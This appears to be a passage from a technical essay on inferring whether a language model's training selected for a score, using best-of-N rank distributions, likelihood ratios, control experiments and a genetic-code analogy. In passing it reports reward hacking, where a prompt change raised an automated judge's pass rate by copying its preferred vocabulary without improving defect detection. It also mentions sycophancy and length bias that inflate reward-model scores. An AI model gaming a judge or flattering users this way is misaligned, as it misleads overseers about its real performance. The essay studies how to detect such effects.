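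The equivalent N is minus one divided by this average, so the average is −0.25 for best-of-4, −0.125 for best-of-8 and −0.0625 for best-of-16. In the experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the average levelled off during training, sooner for smaller N, as expected if each policy was approaching its target. They published the averages only as curves, without exact values, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size. A policy trained only on the winning samples had lower log-percentiles than one that also received the percentile reward. A policy that imitates best-of-8 samples may therefore have an equivalent N below 8.

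They also tried updating the reference model during training, so that the policy repeatedly imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 from a recent version of itself. Log-percentiles under the original reference model then kept rising instead of levelling off. A simplified version uses only two reference samples and gives a penalty of log 16 to an output that scores below both. An output at the median loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches the log-percentile. Google DeepMind used this version to train open models including Gemma 1.1. As in the experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, very rough ranks were enough for training.

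This method is designed to produce best-of-N ranks, so finding such ranks afterwards is not evidence about ordinary training on raw scores. The average log-percentile also would not distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer, since the two can have nearly the same equivalent N. Sessa and colleagues would have had to plot the individual ranks to tell them apart.

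## Whether a top-heavy rank distribution shows selection

Sessa and colleagues could interpret high ranks as selection because they had designed the training to produce them. With most models, a researcher has to infer from the ranks what training did. Yudkowsky thought this kind of inference was simple. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he wrote that the improbability of an outcome without optimization "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer.

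A commenter replied that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. The improbability is a tail area, the probability that an unoptimized process does at least this well. Updating requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The commenter argued that if every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an unoptimized process does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

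### Tail areas and likelihood ratios

Unselected percentiles have a density of 1, so the best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1), is also the likelihood ratio of best-of-N to no selection. The table gives this ratio for a single output.

| Output's percentile | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 368 |

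An output at the 99th percentile is about nine times as likely under best-of-10 as under no selection. But it is 23 times less likely under best-of-1,000 than under no selection, because the best of 1,000 samples rarely ranks that low. For this output, the ratio of its likelihood under best-of-N to its likelihood under no selection peaks near N = 100 and falls below 1 once N exceeds about 645.

The tail area of one in 100 also overstates the evidence, since no value of N gives a likelihood ratio above 37. When the tail probability p is small, the highest ratio that best-of-N can reach is about 0.37/p. The evidence for best-of-N is therefore always at least 1.44 bits less than the bits of selection.

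The commenter conceded that tail areas might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. This is roughly right. If all orders of magnitude of N from one to a million are equally likely, the ratio is about 1/(p ln 10^6), or 7 for an output at the 99th percentile. The ratio rises in proportion to 1/p, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but extending the range of N to 10^12 halves it.

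Likelihood ratios from independent outputs multiply, so ten outputs near the 99th percentile would favor best-of-100 over no selection by a factor of about 5 × 10^15. They would also favor no selection over best-of-1,000 by a factor of 4 × 10^13. But these ratios compare only the hypotheses the researcher included. Yudkowsky also requires that no better description remove the need to talk about optimization. For example, we can explain a coin that always lands heads without supposing that it is optimizing for heads.

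### High ranks without selection for the score

A lower sampling temperature raises ranks whenever the base model's likelier answers are also its better ones. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer is good, mediocre or poor, and the base model gives these 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. With ties broken at random, the mean rank rises from 0.50 to 0.60, about the same as best-of-1.5, even though no answers were selected by score.

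Matching temperatures isn't always enough, because training can make a model more predictable at the same temperature. A better control is to sample the base model at several lower temperatures and rank those outputs among its ordinary samples. If one temperature reproduces the trained model's ranks, sharpening is enough to explain them. Prompts on which the base model's most likely answer scores badly are especially useful, because sharpening lowers the ranks there and selection raises them.

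Imitating a stronger model can also produce high ranks. Suppose the stronger model's scores follow the base model's normal curve, shifted upward. A policy that copies the stronger model perfectly then has the same rank distribution as a policy produced by penalized training on the raw score, so no analysis of the ranks could distinguish the two.

The control is to train a policy by imitation alone. Matrenok and colleagues ran a version of it on programming problems, measuring the average share of test cases that each model's programs passed. Their starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, passed 20.9%. It passed 18.8% after supervised training on correct solutions and 32.7% after their percentile-based training, so imitation doesn't explain the gain. In one respect their control favored imitation, because keeping only correct solutions is itself selection by the score. Training on the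 stronger model's answers without filtering them would measure imitation separately.

General competence is harder to separate, because selecting for one quality raises others that go with it. Shapira and colleagues give the exact size of this effect for best-of-N. Let g be any trait of an output, such as its politeness or its score on another test. Because the best-of-N weight, N·u^(N−1), averages 1 over the base model's outputs, the change in the average of g is

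N × Cov(g, u^(N−1))

where the covariance is taken over base outputs. If 30% of the base answers in the top half of scores contain a worked example, and 10% of those in the bottom half do, then 20% of all answers do. Best-of-10 almost never picks from the bottom half, so it raises the share to 30% even if the score itself ignores examples.

A policy may rank high on a score because training selected for a different quality correlated with it. For example, suppose two scores are normally distributed among base outputs, with a correlation of 0.5. If a policy behaves like best-of-100 on the first score, its mean percentile on the second is about 0.83, which is roughly what best-of-5 selection on the second score would produce.

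Researchers can check for this with a second score that training never rewarded. A much larger rise on the rewarded score points to selection for that score specifically, as with the image generators that improved more on GenEval's own checks than on GenEval2. Wahi describes a starker case from a production system, where a prompt change raised an automated judge's pass rate for a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. Equal rises on both scores could come from general competence or from strong selection for something the scores share.

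A researcher who chooses the score after reading the outputs can make almost any policy look selected. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not what some mind wanted. There is always a preference ordering that puts that string first, but specifying the string takes 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits of apparent optimization. In his account, we use some of the evidence to infer the preferences and some to infer the optimizer's power, and only the remainder supports the claim that the string was optimized.

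Trying many scores carries a similar statistical penalty, so the written plan described earlier fixes the score before any sampling. If nobody knows the right score in advance, half the prompts can be used to find one and the other half to test it. The penalty for searching does not grow with the number of prompts, so a real preference will still show up in the second half.

Length can also mislead, because many reward models give longer answers higher scores. If score and length have a correlation of 0.6 among base outputs, a policy whose answers are one standard deviation longer, and no different otherwise, has a mean percentile of 0.66, about the same as best-of-2. Matrenok and colleagues found strong length bias in policies trained with two methods that convert reward-model scores into preferences between pairs of answers, but not in policies trained with two methods that use the scores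 directly.

To control for length, a researcher can rank each output only against base samples of similar length. This leaves few reference samples if the base model seldom writes answers that long. If only 5% of its samples qualify, for example, 100 samples yield about five usable ones. Matching can also hide real selection. If training rewarded a score that favours length, then the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, and the unmatched ranks correctly reflect that. Matched ranks are more useful for checking whether the policy improved in any other way, so both sets are worth reporting.

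### Selection by training and search at run time

Even if every control points to selection, we cannot tell from the ranks whether it came from training or from software that picks the best of many base-model answers. Ranks depend only on the outputs, the score and the reference samples, so two systems with the same output distribution have the same rank distribution, even if they work differently.

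Wahi distinguishes optimizing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and repeatedly revising a saved prompt. The vocabulary that the judge scored highly entered through the prompt, with no change to the weights. If a company offers a model only through an API, an outside researcher may mistake the effect of a hidden prompt or a best-of-16 step for an effect of training. Someone with the weights can rule this out by sampling the trained policy directly, with a plain prompt and no scorer.

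A similar ambiguity remains inside the policy, because the network may have learned fixed habits that score well, or it may compare possible answers before it writes one. Yudkowsky drew a related distinction with the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers designed once but which had to search for good moves in every game. Ranks measure what a later commenter on his post called "power", which an outside observer can see and which does not depend on how the search works. The commenter used "effort" for the work a particular search method requires.

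Detecting a search requires experiments on the system. For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a researcher can shorten the reasoning and see whether the answers' ranks fall. A steep fall would suggest that some of the selection happens at run time, though the ranks could also fall because the model is unused to answering with less reasoning. The experiment would also miss any search inside the network that doesn't produce text.

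Another approach follows from Yudkowsky's remark that talk of optimization is most useful when people can disturb a system and still predict the outcome, but not the steps toward it. Suppose a policy opens every answer with a short summary because the reward model scores summaries highly. A researcher could write prompts on which a summary scores badly. A policy that summarizes out of fixed habit would rank lower on those prompts, while one that searches for high-scoring answers should drop the summary. Dropping it would not prove that the policy searches, since training may have included similar prompts.

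### When the ranks are flat

Flat ranks do not rule out selection, because the researcher may have measured the wrong score. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a trait that has no covariance with u^(N−1) keeps the same average however large N becomes. A policy could behave like best-of-1,000 on passing software tests and have flat ranks for politeness. A weak correlation between the measured score and the selected one is also easy to miss. If the correlation in the earlier two-score example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best-of-100 policy would have a mean percentile of 0.57 on the second score, and detecting that would take about 100 outputs.

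The effect can also change direction as training gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, the direction depends on whether agreeing answers get higher rewards on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh that average. Training could therefore reduce agreement at one checkpoint and increase it at a later one, and ranks from a checkpoint in between might look flat.

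The base model may also already be optimized for the score. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that checkers needs no optimization power now that a program can play it perfectly. But if that program were the base model, a perfect player would show no selection, because every game would tie and the randomized ranks would be flat. Wahi similarly notes that a reward-hacking exploit may be present before optimization begins. Ranking the same outputs against both an earlier version of the model and the latest one would show how much selection the base model already contained.

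### A case from biology

Biologists have long debated an inference of the same kind about the genetic code, which cells use to translate three-letter RNA words called codons into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. When a cell misreads one letter of a codon, it often still produces the same amino acid or a chemically similar one. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, asked how unusual this is. They scored codes by how much such errors change an amino acid's polar requirement, a measure related to its affinity for water, and compared the natural code with a million random ones.

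The random codes kept the natural code's groups of codons and shuffled the 20 amino acids among them. When every error was equally likely, about one random code in 10,000 beat the natural code. When Freeland and Hurst weighted errors by reported patterns of misreading, only one in a million did. They concluded that the code's structure was what one might expect "were the code the product of selection".

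The natural code hasn't changed since, but its rank has, because later researchers chose different scores and different random codes:

- Geyer and Madany Mamlouk (2018), in *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations*, repeated the original experiment with a fresh million codes and got nearly the same result.
- Gilis et al. (2001), in *Optimality of the genetic code with respect to protein stability*, scored errors by their effect on protein stability and took account of how common each amino acid is.
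- Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, scored a code by the share of mutations that leave several chemical properties unchanged.
- Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, kept Freeland and Hurst's error weights but let almost any codon stand for any amino acid. Ten billion ordinary random codes included none better than the natural one, so they estimated the share with a method designed for rare events.

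| Study | Random codes | Score | Codes that do better | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geyer and Madany Mamlouk | shuffled | polar requirement, equal errors | 124 in a million | 13.0 |
| Geyer and Madany Mamlouk | shuffled | polar requirement, weighted errors | 2 in a million | 18.9 |
| Gilis et al. | shuffled | protein stability | about 2 in a billion | 28.9 |
| Rozhoňová and colleagues | shuffled | several chemical properties | 5.48% (as good or better) | 4.2 |
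| Omachi and colleagues | nearly unrestricted | polar requirement, weighted errors | about 1 in 10^20 | 66 |

Changing the score moved the result from 4 bits to 29, and widening the set of random codes took it to 66. The error weights are still disputed. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, argue that Freeland and Hurst underweighted some third-letter errors, and raise their weight from 1 to about 5 to 8 to match the observed mutation bias. Narrowing the set of random codes also has a large effect. According to *A Realistic Model under which the Genetic Code is Optimal* (2013), the natural code is the best of all when the comparison includes only historically plausible codes, fixes the positions of seven amino acids and uses updated polar requirements.

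The most serious rival explanation is that the code became robust through the way it grew. Massey (2015), in *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness*, simulated codes that start small and expand when cells duplicate the molecules that match amino acids to codons. Each new amino acid resembles an existing one and takes over related codons. Nothing in the simulation selects for resistance to errors. By one measure of similarity between amino acids, the natural code resists errors better than 99.7% of ordinary random codes, but under some versions of the growth rule more than 25% of the simulated codes do better still. The simulated codes are like a policy trained by the same procedure without the scores. They show that growth alone could have produced the robustness, but not that the real code grew this way. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* likewise calls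 the inference from robustness to selection "not necessarily justified".

The natural genetic code is also well short of the most robust code possible. *Evolution of the genetic code* finds that simple swaps of amino acids would improve it. According to *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, it looks robust compared with random codes but much less so compared with the codes that search algorithms find. Its rank is therefore evidence against an extremely strong search for robustness, just as an output at the 99th percentile is evidence against best-of-1,000. The rank is still compatible with weaker selection, or with a search that could change only a few codons at a time. Biologists have only one natural code, so they cannot pool ranks to decide between these explanations, as we could with a model's outputs over many prompts.
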